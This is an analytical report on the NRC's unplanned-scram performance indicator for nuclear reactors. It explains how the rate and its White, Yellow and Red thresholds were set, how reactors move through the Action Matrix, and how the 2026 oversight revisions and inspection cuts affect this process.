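The decision was reasonable, but the pilot tested the industry's replacement for the scram count without testing the industry's objection that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor. The existing count stayed in force at every pilot plant, so operators had the same reason to hesitate throughout. Nobody compared their decisions with those of operators whose manual scrams did not count. The pilot also never tried leaving manual scrams out of the count, which was the Nuclear Energy Institute's original request.

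Scram data could not have settled the matter in any case, because an operator who holds back and recovers the plant leaves no scram to count under either definition. A proper test would need plant computer records of upsets, including those that ended without a manual scram, showing when conditions first called for one and when the operators acted. Researchers could then compare the delays before and after April 2000.

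The share of scrams that operators start is a cruder measure. A fall from its 1998 and 1999 level of 37.6 percent would fit the hesitation theory, but it could equally mean that plants had fixed the kinds of fault that operators usually catch first.

Since the count began, operators have failed to scram reactors when they should have. On 7 July 2003, during a disturbance in one plant's feedwater system, operators received high-level alarms in two moisture separators, which remove water from steam on its way through the turbine. Procedures required a manual scram if both alarms were present, and the NRC recorded a Green violation because the operators had not followed them. At Grand Gulf, power was swinging up and down by more than 10 percent, and the automatic system scrammed the reactor before the operators had done so. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in *Grand Gulf* that the operators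 should have shut it down by hand, and put their failure to do so down to poor judgement. Neither explanation involves the scram count, so these cases are not evidence that the indicator makes operators hesitate.

The 2003 case does show that a company takes some risk if it delays a scram to protect its count, because inspectors can cite it for a scram that should have happened. Diaz made a similar point in 2000, writing that the NRC would consider operators' safety actions, "or lack thereof", in its overall evaluation of a plant. However, a Green violation does not bring a supplemental inspection, whereas a scram that pushes the indicator into White does. Inspectors can give a delay a more serious colour if it adds enough risk, but a company close to the threshold could face less extra oversight for a minor delay than for a scram.

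## How the scram rate is calculated and its thresholds were set

The number of scrams that separates a company from the White threshold depends on how long its reactor has been running. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline, the indicator is the number of unplanned scrams in the last four quarters, scaled to 7,000 critical hours:

$$\text{scram rate} = \frac{\text{unplanned scrams in the last four quarters} \times 7{,}000}{\text{critical hours in the last four quarters}}$$

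The rate is rounded to one decimal place. A rate above 3.0 is White, above 6.0 is Yellow and above 25.0 is Red. A rate of exactly 3.0 is Green, so rounding occasionally decides the colour. For example, three scrams in 6,900 critical hours give 3.0, which is Green, while three in 6,800 give 3.1, which is White.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate is the number of scrams per year for a reactor that runs about 80 percent of the time. The choice of 7,000 hours does not affect which reactors cross a threshold, because it only sets the unit. With 8,760 hours instead, the equivalent White threshold would be about 3.75.

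Because the formula divides by critical hours, two scrams in six months of running give a higher rate than two in a full year. But it weights all critical hours equally, even though some are more eventful than others. Grand Gulf's scram in May 2020 came soon after a restart, when new equipment was running for the first time. A plant that often stops and starts spends more of its critical hours in conditions like these.

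### A worked example

The guideline includes sample data for a reactor whose performance gets worse over a year. The last two numerical columns before the rate are four-quarter totals.

| Quarter | Scrams | Critical hours | Scrams in four quarters | Hours in four quarters | Rate | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 1998 | 1 | 2,160 | 2 | 7,456 | 1.9 | Green |
| July–September 1998 | 1 | 2,136 | 3 | 8,592 | 2.4 | Green |
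| October–December 1998 | 2 | 2,136 | 5 | 8,568 | 4.1 | White |
| January–March 1999 | 2 | 1,751 | 6 | 8,183 | 5.1 | White |

The rate for the third quarter of 1998 is 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,592, or 2.4. For the fourth quarter, it is 5 × 7,000 ÷ 8,568, or 4.1. The hours barely changed, but the rate rose because the new quarter had two scrams and the quarter that dropped out of the total had none.

Old scrams leave the total just as abruptly. If this reactor had run normally after March 1999 without another scram, its rate would have stayed White for two more quarters, then fallen to about 1.7 at the end of the year. The colour is based on the last twelve months, so it can lag well behind an improvement at the plant.

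### Reactors with few critical hours

The NRC displays "N/A" instead of a rate when a reactor has fewer than 2,400 critical hours in four quarters. The guideline does not explain the choice of 2,400, but it may be meant to keep a single scram from turning the indicator White, which would happen below about 2,300 hours. One scram in 2,400 hours gives a rate of 2.9, which is just Green.

The company still has to report its scrams and hours. A missing rate does not indicate good performance, since a reactor may have few critical hours because serious trouble has kept it shut down.

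Above the floor, the number of scrams needed to reach each colour still varies a lot:

| Critical hours in four quarters | Scrams to reach White | Scrams to reach Yellow | Scrams to reach Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 7,000 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 7 | 29 |
| 8,760 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

Grand Gulf's five scrams in 2020 turned its indicator Yellow because the reactor had run for only about 5,500 hours. The same five scrams over 8,000 hours would have given a rate of 4.4, which is White. The higher rate is the correct estimate if scrams occur in proportion to running time, but it is more uncertain because it is based on fewer hours of operation. The formula does not include a measure of that uncertainty.

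### Where 3.0 came from

An appendix to Travers's paper proposing the oversight process explains how NRC staff chose the thresholds. They wanted thresholds that would detect meaningful changes without many false alarms, which would waste inspectors' time. They intended the White threshold to mark the edge of what plants in general could achieve, allowing for random variation in events like scrams.

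The Nuclear Energy Institute supplied histograms of the highest value each plant had recorded on each indicator. For each indicator, the NRC staff chose a round figure that would leave about 95 percent of plants in Green. The vast majority of plants had stayed below three scrams a year throughout the three years of scram data. The staff also cited a draft study of events from 1987 to 1995, which put the average at 2.1 scrams per reactor-year.

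These two pieces of evidence do not fit together well, probably because the average included the late 1980s, when scrams were more common. If plants had still been averaging 2.1 scrams a year, chance alone would have pushed far more than 5 percent of them above three at least once in three years. In 1998 and 1999, the industry had 178 scrams, or fewer than one per reactor per year. The threshold of 3.0 was already more than three times the industry average when the process began.

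Because the calculation uses each plant's highest value, the 95 percent is the share of plants that would have stayed Green throughout the period. The share in Green at any one time would normally be higher, since plants have their worst years at different times.

#### Why the staff used a percentile

A common alternative is to set the threshold two standard deviations above the mean for all plants. The staff rejected this because a few very poor performers could raise the threshold and make it easier for other plants to pass.

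Suppose nineteen plants each had two scrams in their worst year and a twentieth had twelve. A threshold set at the mean plus two standard deviations would be 6.9. If the twentieth plant had twenty scrams instead, the threshold would rise to 10.7, even though the other nineteen plants were unchanged. A threshold set to leave 95 percent of plants in Green would be the same in both cases.

The percentile is the better choice for finding outliers, but it will always pick out about 5 percent of the plants used to set it, whether they are dangerous or only a little worse than an excellent group. The staff did not apply the same reasoning to every indicator. According to the NRC's technical basis document, they based the thresholds for power changes and for failures of safety functions on the industry mean plus one standard deviation.

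The staff checked that the risk at a threshold of 3.0 was acceptable, but they did not derive the threshold from risk estimates. Companies' own risk studies had assumed an average of 7.4 scrams a year, more than twice the threshold. In the models the staff tested, a rate of 3.0 raised the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the fuel by less than 1 in 100,000. A White scram rate therefore mainly shows that a plant has a higher rate than most plants had in the 1990s.

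### Where 6.0 and 25.0 came from

The two higher thresholds came from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA model combines the frequency of each initiating event with the probabilities that the equipment and operators meant to handle it will fail. This gives the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor per year of an accident that damages the fuel.

The staff first had to decide how much extra risk each colour should represent. No NRC rule defined unacceptable risk as a number, so they borrowed from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers permanent changes to the conditions of a plant's licence. Under that guide, the NRC might accept a change that added between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to the annual core damage frequency, but not a larger increase. The staff argued that uncorrected poor operation would have the same effect as a permanent change, so they set the Yellow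 threshold at an increase of 1 in 100,000. They set the Red threshold, which was to mean truly unacceptable performance, ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000.

They then raised the scram frequency in a set of PRA models until the core damage frequency increased by those amounts. Seven were simplified models that the NRC had developed, and six belonged to plant owners. The Nuclear Energy Institute supplied results from another twelve owners' models, without naming the plants.

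In their own runs, the staff increased the frequency only of events that plants expect from time to time. They left out rare and more dangerous ones, such as pipe breaks in the coolant system and the loss of outside power. Doubling the frequency of every kind of event would have shown only that the risk doubles too. The NRC would also almost certainly send inspectors after any of the rare events, whatever the scram rate.

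Selected results from Travers show how far apart the models were. The figures for Palo Verde and for the owner's model of Brunswick cover the more common, less complicated scrams.

| Model | Normal scrams per year in the model | Scrams per year that add 1 in 100,000 | Scrams per year that add 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed plant 2 (owner's) | 1.4 | 4.5 | Not supplied |
| Palo Verde (owner's) | 2.85 | 6 | Under 30 |
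| San Onofre (NRC's) | 2.49 | 6.4 | About 50 |
| Brunswick (NRC's) | 2.8 | 7.3 | Over 50 |
| Brunswick (owner's) | 2.27 | 11.35 | Over 100 |
| Kewaunee (NRC's) | 2.25 | Over 10 | About 35 |
| Surry (owner's) | 2.75 | Over 10 | Over 100 |
| Unnamed plant 5 (owner's) | 2.75 | 70 | Not supplied |

One owner's model produced no usable result for scrams. In 21 of the other 24 models, a plant would need more than six scrams a year to raise its yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000. The staff set the Yellow threshold at 6.0, near the low end of the range, so it is cautious for most plants.

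Two of the unnamed plants reached the limit with fewer than five scrams, one at 4.5 and the other at 4.66. The staff mentioned only the first, and discounted it because the Nuclear Energy Institute had scaled up all the scrams in its models, including those that follow a loss of outside power. That reason is fair, and it would apply equally to the second plant.

The Red threshold had less support. Only eleven models produced a figure for an increase of 1 in 10,000, and the lowest, Palo Verde's, was somewhere under 30. The staff set the threshold at 25 and described this level as "realistically unachievable".

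Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. In models of this kind, added risk should be proportional to added scrams, so ten times the added risk should require about ten times as many additional scrams. At Kewaunee, it apparently required at most about four times as many. The results from the two models of the Brunswick plant differ by more than half. The thresholds are best understood as round numbers chosen from rough calculations, even though they are now written with a decimal place.

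The calculations also left out the release of radioactivity, because it was hard to estimate with the models. The staff considered this acceptable because other indicators and inspections covered containment.

#### One year's scrams and a long-run average

A PRA model takes a long-run average frequency as its input, but the indicator is a count from a single year. A plant that averages four scrams a year will sometimes have seven without any change in its underlying risk. The staff allowed for this variation when they set the White threshold, but not when they set the Yellow one.

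Their defence was that the figure was "only an indicator of performance rather than a criterion for regulatory action". The NRC still gives this reason in its technical basis document. The defence is weak because the same document describes Yellow as performance that will result in specific NRC actions. A better argument is that the extra caution does little harm, because a Yellow result leads to closer inspection, which can establish whether the plant has a lasting problem.

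### How much risk one more scram adds

Travers did not publish a risk per scram, but the results allow a rough estimate. At San Onofre, going from 2.49 to 6.4 scrams a year added 1 in 100,000 to the core damage frequency. Dividing that added risk by the 3.9 additional scrams implies that, if the model was right, about one ordinary scram in 390,000 at that plant would have ended in damage to the fuel.

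The same calculation gives about 1 in 310,000 for unnamed plant 2 and 1 in 6.7 million for unnamed plant 5. Both figures include some of the rarer events, so they probably overstate the risk of an ordinary trip. Even so, a scram at plant 2 carried more than twenty times the risk of a scram at plant 5.

If plants 2 and 5 each went from one scram a year to four, both would turn White in a normal year of operation. At plant 2, the change would add almost 1 in 100,000 to the core damage frequency, close to the increase that Yellow is meant to indicate. At plant 5, it would add about 1 in 2.2 million, less than half the smallest increase that the NRC's scale for plant changes distinguishes.

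The staff also tested what happened when several indicators deteriorated together. With all the indicators in the Brunswick model at their White thresholds, the core damage frequency rose by less than 1 in a million. With all of them at their Yellow thresholds, it rose by between 1.4 and 2.1 in 100,000, depending on which threshold the staff used for the emergency generators. At Surry, the corresponding increase was just under 1 in 100,000. The combined effect was roughly the sum of the individual effects, and the staff concluded that the NRC should treat two or more White indicators as more significant than one.

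### One threshold for every reactor

The spread between the models suggests that a single set of thresholds may not suit all reactors. The staff called their sample too small to be definitive and proposed more studies of whether thresholds should differ by plant type or even by individual plant. Palo Verde was an obvious candidate for its own thresholds because it cannot use "feed and bleed", a backup way of cooling the core by pumping water in and letting it escape. After a scram, it depends entirely on its auxiliary feedwater pumps to remove the heat.

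According to the NRC's technical basis document, the change in risk behind a given indicator value "may vary considerably from one plant to another", and the NRC has never resolved this difference for scrams. The industry guideline allows for site-specific thresholds, and a company whose plant has an unusual design that often puts it in White can explain this in a public comment beside its figures.

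The NRC did change its approach for safety equipment. Its original indicators measured the share of time that pumps and generators were unavailable. In a report on replacing them, one of the NRC's concerns was that the generic thresholds did not account for differences in risk. In April 2006 it introduced an index that converts each plant's equipment problems into an estimated change in core damage frequency. The White, Yellow and Red thresholds are now set at the same amounts of added risk for every plant, but the number of equipment failures needed to reach them varies by plant.

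A similar index could be built for scrams, but it would probably work badly. The equipment index turns White at an added risk of 1 in a million. On the inferred figures above, plant 2 would pass that point with one scram more than normal, while plant 5 would need seven more. Inspectors would react to single scrams at plant 2 and ignore a long run of them at plant 5, even though a run of scrams can be a sign of poor maintenance or management at either plant. The colour would also depend on the choice of model. Brunswick's Yellow threshold would have been about 7 on the NRC's model and 11 on the owner's.

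A reactor could instead have a threshold based on its own past performance. *Proposed Improvements to the NRC Inspection and Assessment Programs* (1999) presents the case for this. It is a letter to the NRC's chairman from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of technical experts that advises the Commission. The committee supported the new process overall but thought its purpose was unclear. In its view, plants needed different thresholds if the aim was to check that each kept up its own acceptable level of performance, while a common threshold made sense if the aim was to find plants that did worse than the rest of the industry. The committee had discussed giving each plant its own profile and watching for trends away from it.

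A profile of this kind would rest on very few scrams. A plant that averages one scram a year needs many years of data to establish what is normal for it, and by then its equipment and managers may have changed. It would also be odd to inspect a plant that went from no scrams to two while ignoring one that had always had three. The threshold common to all plants is a crude measure of risk but a defensible way to decide where to look more closely. Readers can also check with a calculator whether a plant has crossed it, which matters in a process meant to replace opaque judgements.

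In Taiwan, the Nuclear Safety Commission's *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, last updated in January 2024, lists the same thresholds as the NRC (3.0, 6.0 and 25 scrams per 7,000 critical hours over four quarters) but describes the bands more mildly. Taiwan's highest band signals a significant reduction in safety margin, which is how the NRC describes Yellow, whereas the NRC's Red means an unacceptable loss of margin. The matching numbers are not independent evidence that the thresholds are right, because the NRC derived them from American plants and risk criteria.

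### A Red threshold that no plant will reach

At 8,000 critical hours, a reactor would need 29 scrams to turn Red, or about one every eleven and a half days of running. The NRC or the plant's owner would very probably step in before this had gone on for a year.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected to thresholds of this kind in October 2001, and NRC staff replied the following January. The committee accepted most of the reply but wrote in *The Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2002) that some thresholds for the risk-based indicators were still "not meaningful". It wanted the thresholds to reflect the point at which the NRC would really act, and how urgently. In a letter of March 2003, the committee confirmed that its concern had included the boundary between Yellow and Red.

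The best defence of the Red threshold of 25.0 is that it is consistent with inspection findings. One principle behind the oversight process was that crossing an indicator threshold should mean the same for safety as an inspection finding of the same colour. If Red stands for an added risk of 1 in 10,000, that corresponds to 25 scrams or more in the models. Lowering the threshold to a more plausible figure, such as 12, would make a Red scram rate far less serious than a Red inspection finding.

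That argument justifies the Red threshold but doesn't make it useful. In practice, the scram rate has only two working thresholds, though including Red in the table suggests that the indicator can warn of unacceptable performance. The NRC could have left Red blank for scrams, as it did for indicators that it could not connect to risk. A plant with dangerous weaknesses would have to reach Red in some other way, most likely through an inspection.

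### Whether to reset the thresholds

The scram thresholds have not changed since they were proposed in 1999, though the industry's scram rate has fallen. In March 2000, after companies had submitted historical data, the NRC changed the White thresholds of several other indicators and lowered the one for power changes from 8 to 6.

The NRC's technical basis document still describes the White threshold of 3.0 as a way to identify "outliers from industry norms". If most reactors now have less than one scram a year, a plant with three in a normal year is clearly an outlier, but it is still rated Green. The threshold has in effect become a fixed minimum standard based on performance in the 1990s.

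In its 1999 letter, the advisory committee warned that if the NRC regularly recalculated the thresholds so that 95 percent of plants passed, every improvement by the industry would make the standard stricter. The committee called this "continual ratcheting" and said the thresholds could become a new regulatory requirement in practice. It had no such objection to thresholds that the NRC set once and left alone. The NRC could still use those to identify possible outliers, and then consider whether each plant's performance was unacceptable.

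In practice, the NRC has kept the thresholds fixed since 2000. Companies therefore know what they have to achieve and do not face extra inspection because their competitors improved. Fixed thresholds also avoid spending inspectors' time on differences that matter little for safety. If the thresholds were recalculated as the industry improved, about one plant in twenty would fail even if the whole industry were excellent.

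Plants have so few scrams that the NRC could only make the standard stricter in whole scrams. At 8,000 critical hours, the fourth scram raises the rate from 2.6 to 3.5, so any White threshold between 2.6 and 3.4 has the same effect. A threshold of 2.0 would turn the third scram White, and a threshold of 1.0 would turn the second White. At 1.0, many ordinary plants would exceed the threshold through bad luck. Counting over three years instead of one would allow a lower threshold with fewer false alarms, but it would take longer to detect that a plant had suddenly got worse.

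These are good reasons not to recalculate the threshold every year, but weaker reasons never to review it. A single, announced change to 2.0 would avoid continual ratcheting and better serve the threshold's stated purpose of finding outliers. But it would also lead to more supplemental inspections at plants whose added risk is small, so the case for it depends on whether those inspections would find problems that the baseline programme misses.

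## What happens when a reactor crosses a threshold

When a reactor's scram rate turns White, the NRC sends inspectors to check whether the company understands why the reactor keeps tripping. The NRC does not fine the company or order the reactor to shut down. The inspection's depth depends on the colour of the indicator and on what else is wrong at the plant.

### Each scram gets its own follow-up first

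By the time an indicator turns White, inspectors have normally looked at every scram in the count. Resident inspectors follow up unplanned scrams as they happen under inspection procedure IP 71153, whatever the colour of the indicator. If a single scram looks significant, NRC managers also screen it under Management Directive 8.3, which governs the agency's incident investigations, and they can send a special team of inspectors even if the plant's scram rate is Green.

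The NRC has slightly reduced this routine follow-up. King reported that a September 2025 revision gave inspectors clearer guidance on when to switch to another procedure and told them not to reinspect events they had already covered elsewhere.

After the pump failure in May, an inspector would want to know why the pump failed and whether the operators and standby equipment responded properly. After a fourth scram in a year, the inspector would also want to know whether the four have something in common, such as poor maintenance, and whether the company has noticed. Inspectors may raise these broader questions in routine trend reviews, but they must raise them once the reactor crosses the threshold.

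### The columns of the Action Matrix

NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), an inspection manual chapter known as IMC 0305 and last revised on 14 May 2026, contains the Action Matrix, which sorts reactors into five columns. A performance indicator and an inspection finding of the same colour normally count equally.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | NRC inspection | Who meets the company |
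|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All results Green | Baseline only | No special meeting |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more White results | Baseline and IP 95001 | A branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow result | Baseline and IP 95002 | The head of the NRC region |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Baseline and IP 95003 | The NRC's top staff official, and the Commission |
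| 5. Unacceptable Performance | NRC judgement that it lacks reasonable assurance of safe operation | Special oversight of a shut-down plant | The NRC's top staff official, and the Commission |

A reactor enters Column 5 only if the NRC decides it has lost confidence in the company, for example because managers have repeatedly failed to fix serious problems. The NRC then orders the reactor to shut down. No number of scrams triggers this automatically. A Red scram rate would put a reactor in Column 4, but no plant is likely to have one, so in practice the scram rate alone can move a reactor no further than Column 3.

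The manual is inconsistent about when a reactor moves to Column 4. One passage still describes moving a reactor there if a cornerstone stays degraded for more than five consecutive quarters, but the entry criteria omit this condition. If a plant's scram rate stayed Yellow for six quarters, the NRC would have to choose which passage to follow.

In rare cases the NRC can inspect a reactor more or less than its column in the table prescribes. The regional office has to explain its reasons in a memorandum, the agency's executive director for operations has to approve it, and the NRC publishes the result. The reactor stays in the same column. The NRC therefore keeps some of the discretion that made the old system unpopular, but outsiders can see when the agency uses it.

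### Whether White results add up

Before the May 2026 revision, three White results in one performance area moved a reactor to Column 3. Suppose a plant had too many scrams, too many unplanned power changes and a White inspection finding about pump maintenance. All three belong to reactor safety, so the plant would have been in Column 3. Under the revision, it would stay in Column 2, as would a plant with five White results.

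NRC staff proposed the change in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). They argued that White results have only low to moderate significance, that the change would bring the process closer to its original design, and that no plant since 2015 had reached Column 3 by accumulating White results. The Commission approved the change in a staff requirements memorandum dated 26 January 2026.

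One commissioner, Crowell, voted against this part of the package. Crowell wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that three White findings in one area suggested a decline that needed more oversight, and that the lack of cases since 2015 could equally mean the programme was working as intended.

The lack of cases doesn't help either side much, because dropping a rule that never came into play removes almost no burden. Crowell has the better argument about how the NRC should treat the rare plant that does collect three Whites. On risk alone the staff have a point, because the 1999 modelling found little added risk even with every indicator at its White threshold. But the designers wanted two or more Whites to count for more than one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about the original design. Several Whites at once may also point to weak management, even where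 the added risk is small.

If several White results fall in the same cornerstone, the company must still analyse them together as well as separately, and inspectors review that analysis. But a plant with three Whites no longer automatically gets the wider investigation that comes with Column 3.

The Commission also decided that a White inspection finding no longer counts towards the columns if the company identified the problem itself. Inspectors still check the correction. The staff estimated that about 20 percent of the White findings from 2015 to 2024 would have qualified. The scram indicator has no equivalent credit and has little need for one, because companies notice a reactor trip without an incentive to look for it.

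#### One fault, two results

A single fault can cause a scram and also lead to an inspection finding. If poor maintenance causes the fourth scram of the year, the indicator may turn White, and inspectors may also issue a White finding about the maintenance. To avoid counting the same fault twice, the NRC recalculates the scram rate without that scram. If the rate is still White, both the indicator and the finding count. If it drops to Green, only the finding counts, although the published indicator keeps its colour.

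Now that White results no longer count cumulatively, the calculation matters mostly for Yellow results. One Yellow puts a reactor in Column 3 and two put it in Column 4, so leaving out a single scram could determine whether a company has to explain itself to the Commission.

### What inspectors ask

In all three supplemental inspections, the company investigates first and the inspectors then judge its work.

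Under IP 95001, the inspection for Column 2, inspectors review the company's analysis of causes and its planned corrections. At a plant with four scrams, they would check that the company had explained each one, looked for shared causes, and chosen corrections that addressed those causes. Afterwards, an NRC manager discusses the results with the company, sometimes only in a conference call. The May changes, listed in NRC (2026), added guidance for cases where inspectors come across a problem with safety culture.

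Under IP 95002, which applies to Column 3, the NRC region also makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends. If the scrams came from badly designed turbine controls, for example, inspectors might examine other recent design work. The company's analysis must also consider whether its safety culture caused or significantly contributed to the problem. If inspectors conclude that it did and the company missed this, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment of the culture. The meeting that follows should normally be public.

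The inspection for Column 4, IP 95003, is much broader. The NRC expects the company to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture, and inspectors either validate that assessment or do their own. The NRC also expects the company to meet with the Commission, usually within six months. The NRC's regional office then issues a Confirmatory Action Letter, which records what the company has promised to do. The reactor stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that the company has kept those promises, even if every result that put it there has been closed. The NRC can also order changes, including a shutdown.

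Under the NRC's fee rules, the agency bills inspectors' work to the plant where they do it, even if they are resident inspectors from another site. A company whose plant has a White scram rate therefore pays inspection fees, and its own staff spend time on the investigation. This helps explain why the industry has argued so persistently about what counts toward the rate.

### From a White quarter back to normal oversight

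The formal response is slow. Suppose a reactor has its fourth scram in twelve months on 10 April. The quarter ends on 30 June, and the company reports its data by 21 July. The regional office has until mid-August to complete its quarterly review and normally sends a letter by the start of September, nearly five months after the scram. The NRC then treats the reactor as having been in Column 2 since 1 April.

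The resident inspectors knew about the April scram when it happened, so this delay is less alarming than it would be if the NRC relied on the indicator to learn about scrams. The region can also start planning the inspection before the data arrives if it can see that a rate is going to cross a threshold.

If the inspectors are satisfied, the White result stops counting on the date of their closing meeting with the company. Once the NRC has issued the inspection report and a follow-up letter, the reactor goes back to Column 1, provided it has no other open results. If the inspectors are not satisfied, the result stays open and they return.

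A company cannot avoid the inspection by waiting for the indicator to return to Green. Scrams drop out of the total after a year, so the indicator can return to Green before inspectors arrive. When that happens, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the indicator's earlier colour, which keeps the reactor in Column 2 until the inspection is complete.

Inspectors may accept the company's corrections while the last four quarters still contain too many scrams. The NRC's website then shows a White indicator for a reactor in Column 1. The two are consistent because the indicator describes the past year, while the column describes what the NRC still needs to do.

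If the reactor scrams again after the inspection, the regional office first considers whether the corrections have had enough time to work. If they have had enough time, inspectors can examine why they failed and may cite the company for not fixing the problem. If the rate reaches Yellow, the reactor moves to Column 3.

Outsiders can follow most of this process because the NRC publishes the indicators, inspection reports, assessment letters and each reactor's current column in the Action Matrix. It withholds details of security problems. Every plant receives an assessment letter each year, which includes an inspection plan covering about two years.

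### What one scram was worth at Grand Gulf

Entergy tried to leave one scram out of Grand Gulf's 2020 count. Without that scram, the rate would have been White instead of Yellow, so the dispute was about which column of the NRC's Action Matrix applied to the plant.

Under the current procedures, a White rate alone would lead to a review of the company's analysis and a discussion with a branch chief or division director. A Yellow rate would lead to an independent NRC assessment of how far the problem extended, questions about safety culture, and a public meeting with the head of the region. One Yellow result was already enough for Column 3 in 2020, so the disputed scram determined which level of oversight applied.

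The case also shows a limit of the whole approach, since inspectors can't know whether new equipment will work until the plant runs with it, even if they find the explanation convincing and the plan sensible. Grand Gulf's indicator had already crossed a threshold in 2018, which should have led to a supplemental inspection then too. Entergy acted on the problem, but the turbine controls it installed to fix it caused new scrams. Grand Gulf is only one case, and plants where the extra inspection prevented further scrams would attract much less attention.

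### Where reactors stand now

The NRC's annual letters for 2025 placed 90 of 95 US reactors in Column 1, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The 90 included Palisades in Michigan, which had regained its operational status but had not restarted. The other five were in Column 2: Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Project Unit 2, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and both units at Watts Bar in Tennessee. No reactor was in Columns 3, 4 or 5.

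Each of the five reactors in Column 2 had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve. An item can be an indicator or an inspection finding in any cornerstone, so a reactor can be in Column 2 without having had too many scrams.

The higher columns have been nearly empty for years. The 2025 staff proposal counted only two plants that had moved into Column 3 since 2016. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) lists 22 White inspection findings outside security between January 2023 and June 2026, and no Yellow or Red findings. A reactor now needs a Yellow or Red result to move above Column 2, because White results no longer add up, and Yellow and Red results have become very rare.

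### Fewer hours of baseline inspection

A supplemental inspection comes on top of the baseline programme, which the NRC has just cut by 38 percent. In 2000 the baseline took about 2,165 hours of direct inspection per site each year. By the time of King's review it took 2,012 hours, a figure based on a site with two pressurized water reactors. The cut would leave roughly 1,250 hours.

The cut came in stages. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples each procedure allows. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum. The Commission approved most of the remaining changes on 25 March 2026. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the 38 percent also included proposed changes to security inspections, which the Commission approved on 2 April. The revised programme took effect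 on 1 July, according to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026).

The clearest cut was to engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. The staff proposed an annual inspection of 175 hours, but the Commission changed this to one every three years in its March memorandum. That averages about 58 hours a year, nearly 80 percent less than before.

The Commission was more cautious about the team inspection of how companies find and fix their own problems. King's staff wanted to make it part of other work, because the team visits had produced none of the 12 White findings made under that procedure in ten years. The Commission kept the visits but made them smaller and moved them from every two years to every three. The NRC's September version of the procedure allows 64 to 81 hours for each site visit.

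The NRC still used the 38 percent figure after the vote, even though the staff's calculation had assumed annual engineering inspections. Holding those inspections every three years instead removes another 117 hours a year, and the retained team visits add back fewer than 30. Unless the agency has added hours elsewhere, the actual reduction may be above 40 percent.

#### The case for the cut

Before the staff began their review, Congress had required the NRC, through the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to identify ways to make its inspections more efficient. The president had also directed it, in an executive order of May 2025, to revise the oversight process to "reduce unnecessary burdens".

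The staff mainly argued that plants had improved a great deal since 2000 while inspection hours had barely changed. Weaver agreed in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, reasoning that the risk had fallen partly because plants added backup equipment after the Fukushima accident. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in a press release that the changes would let the regulator and the industry "focus on what matters most today" (NRC, 2026).

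The most persuasive evidence concerns particular inspections. If inspectors have repeated a check for years and found almost nothing, they probably won't find much the next time. King's staff also found overlapping procedures, such as three that each dealt partly with flooding and bad weather.

#### The case against it

The general argument that better performance justifies fewer inspection hours is weaker. Plants achieved their recent record while the NRC inspected each site for about 2,000 hours a year, which doesn't establish how they will perform with 1,250. King conceded that it was "not possible to produce an exact correlation" between inspection hours and the ability to assess a plant. The choice of a 38 percent cut therefore depends on judgement, however much data went into it.

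Crowell had warned in the earlier vote that the review could not consist only of cutting the frequency, number or scope of inspections. Crowell wanted data to support each reduction and the remaining process to catch any decline as early as possible. The Commission put almost the same words into its January instructions to the staff.

Recent inspection results will be a poor guide to whether it worked. The number of findings fell from 466 in 2023 to 299 in 2025, but a government shutdown prevented some of the 2025 inspections, and inspectors switched to smaller samples halfway through that year. In April 2026 the NRC also raised the threshold for recording a minor problem as a Green finding, so findings will probably keep falling even if plants don't improve. Scram counts don't have this weakness because reactors trip regardless of whether they are being inspected.

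This makes it more awkward that the NRC left its indicators unchanged. In June 2025 the staff planned to develop new indicators that covered more of each cornerstone, and then to cut inspections in the areas they covered. They dropped that plan after industry representatives pointed out that the NRC already had access to plant data it could use to direct inspections. The agency then cut the inspections without the better indicators meant to make up for them.

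The cut also affects who responds when a threshold is crossed. King expects regional offices to have fewer inspectors to spare, so resident inspectors will use some of their freed time to help with supplemental inspections and responses to individual events. The NRC as a whole lost 357 staff and hired 72 in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year. Resident inspectors' knowledge of their plants should help, but at a plant with four scrams, they may already have accepted the company's explanation of each one. An inspector from elsewhere might more easily see what all four have in common.

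The NRC planned to turn next to the performance indicators and to the reactive inspections that follow significant events.

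## Companion indicators for complicated scrams and unplanned power changes

The basic scram count gives a routine trip and a total loss of feedwater the same weight, and it misses upsets that stop short of a scram. The NRC has a companion indicator for each gap. One counts scrams with complications, and the other counts unplanned power changes. Either can turn White and bring a supplemental inspection, but neither has a Yellow or Red band. In 2026 the industry asked the NRC to abolish the indicator for complicated scrams.

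### The first attempt to measure severity

The oversight process began with a different severity indicator, which counted scrams with loss of normal heat removal over a three-year period. After a scram, a plant normally removes the remaining heat by pumping in water with its main feedwater pumps and sending the steam to its condenser. If this fails, the plant depends on backup systems. In March 2000, NRC staff lowered the White threshold from 4.0 to 2.0 after reviewing historical data, so a third such scram in three years turned the indicator White.

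Companies and inspectors often disagreed about what counted as a "loss" of normal heat removal. In one case, high water in a boiling water reactor tripped the main feedwater pumps. Operators could have restarted two of them from the control room once the water level fell, but they kept using a backup system that was already running. The plant had stopped using its normal means of removing heat but could have returned to it. If such a scram counted, operators would have a reason to restart the main pumps just to protect the plant's record.

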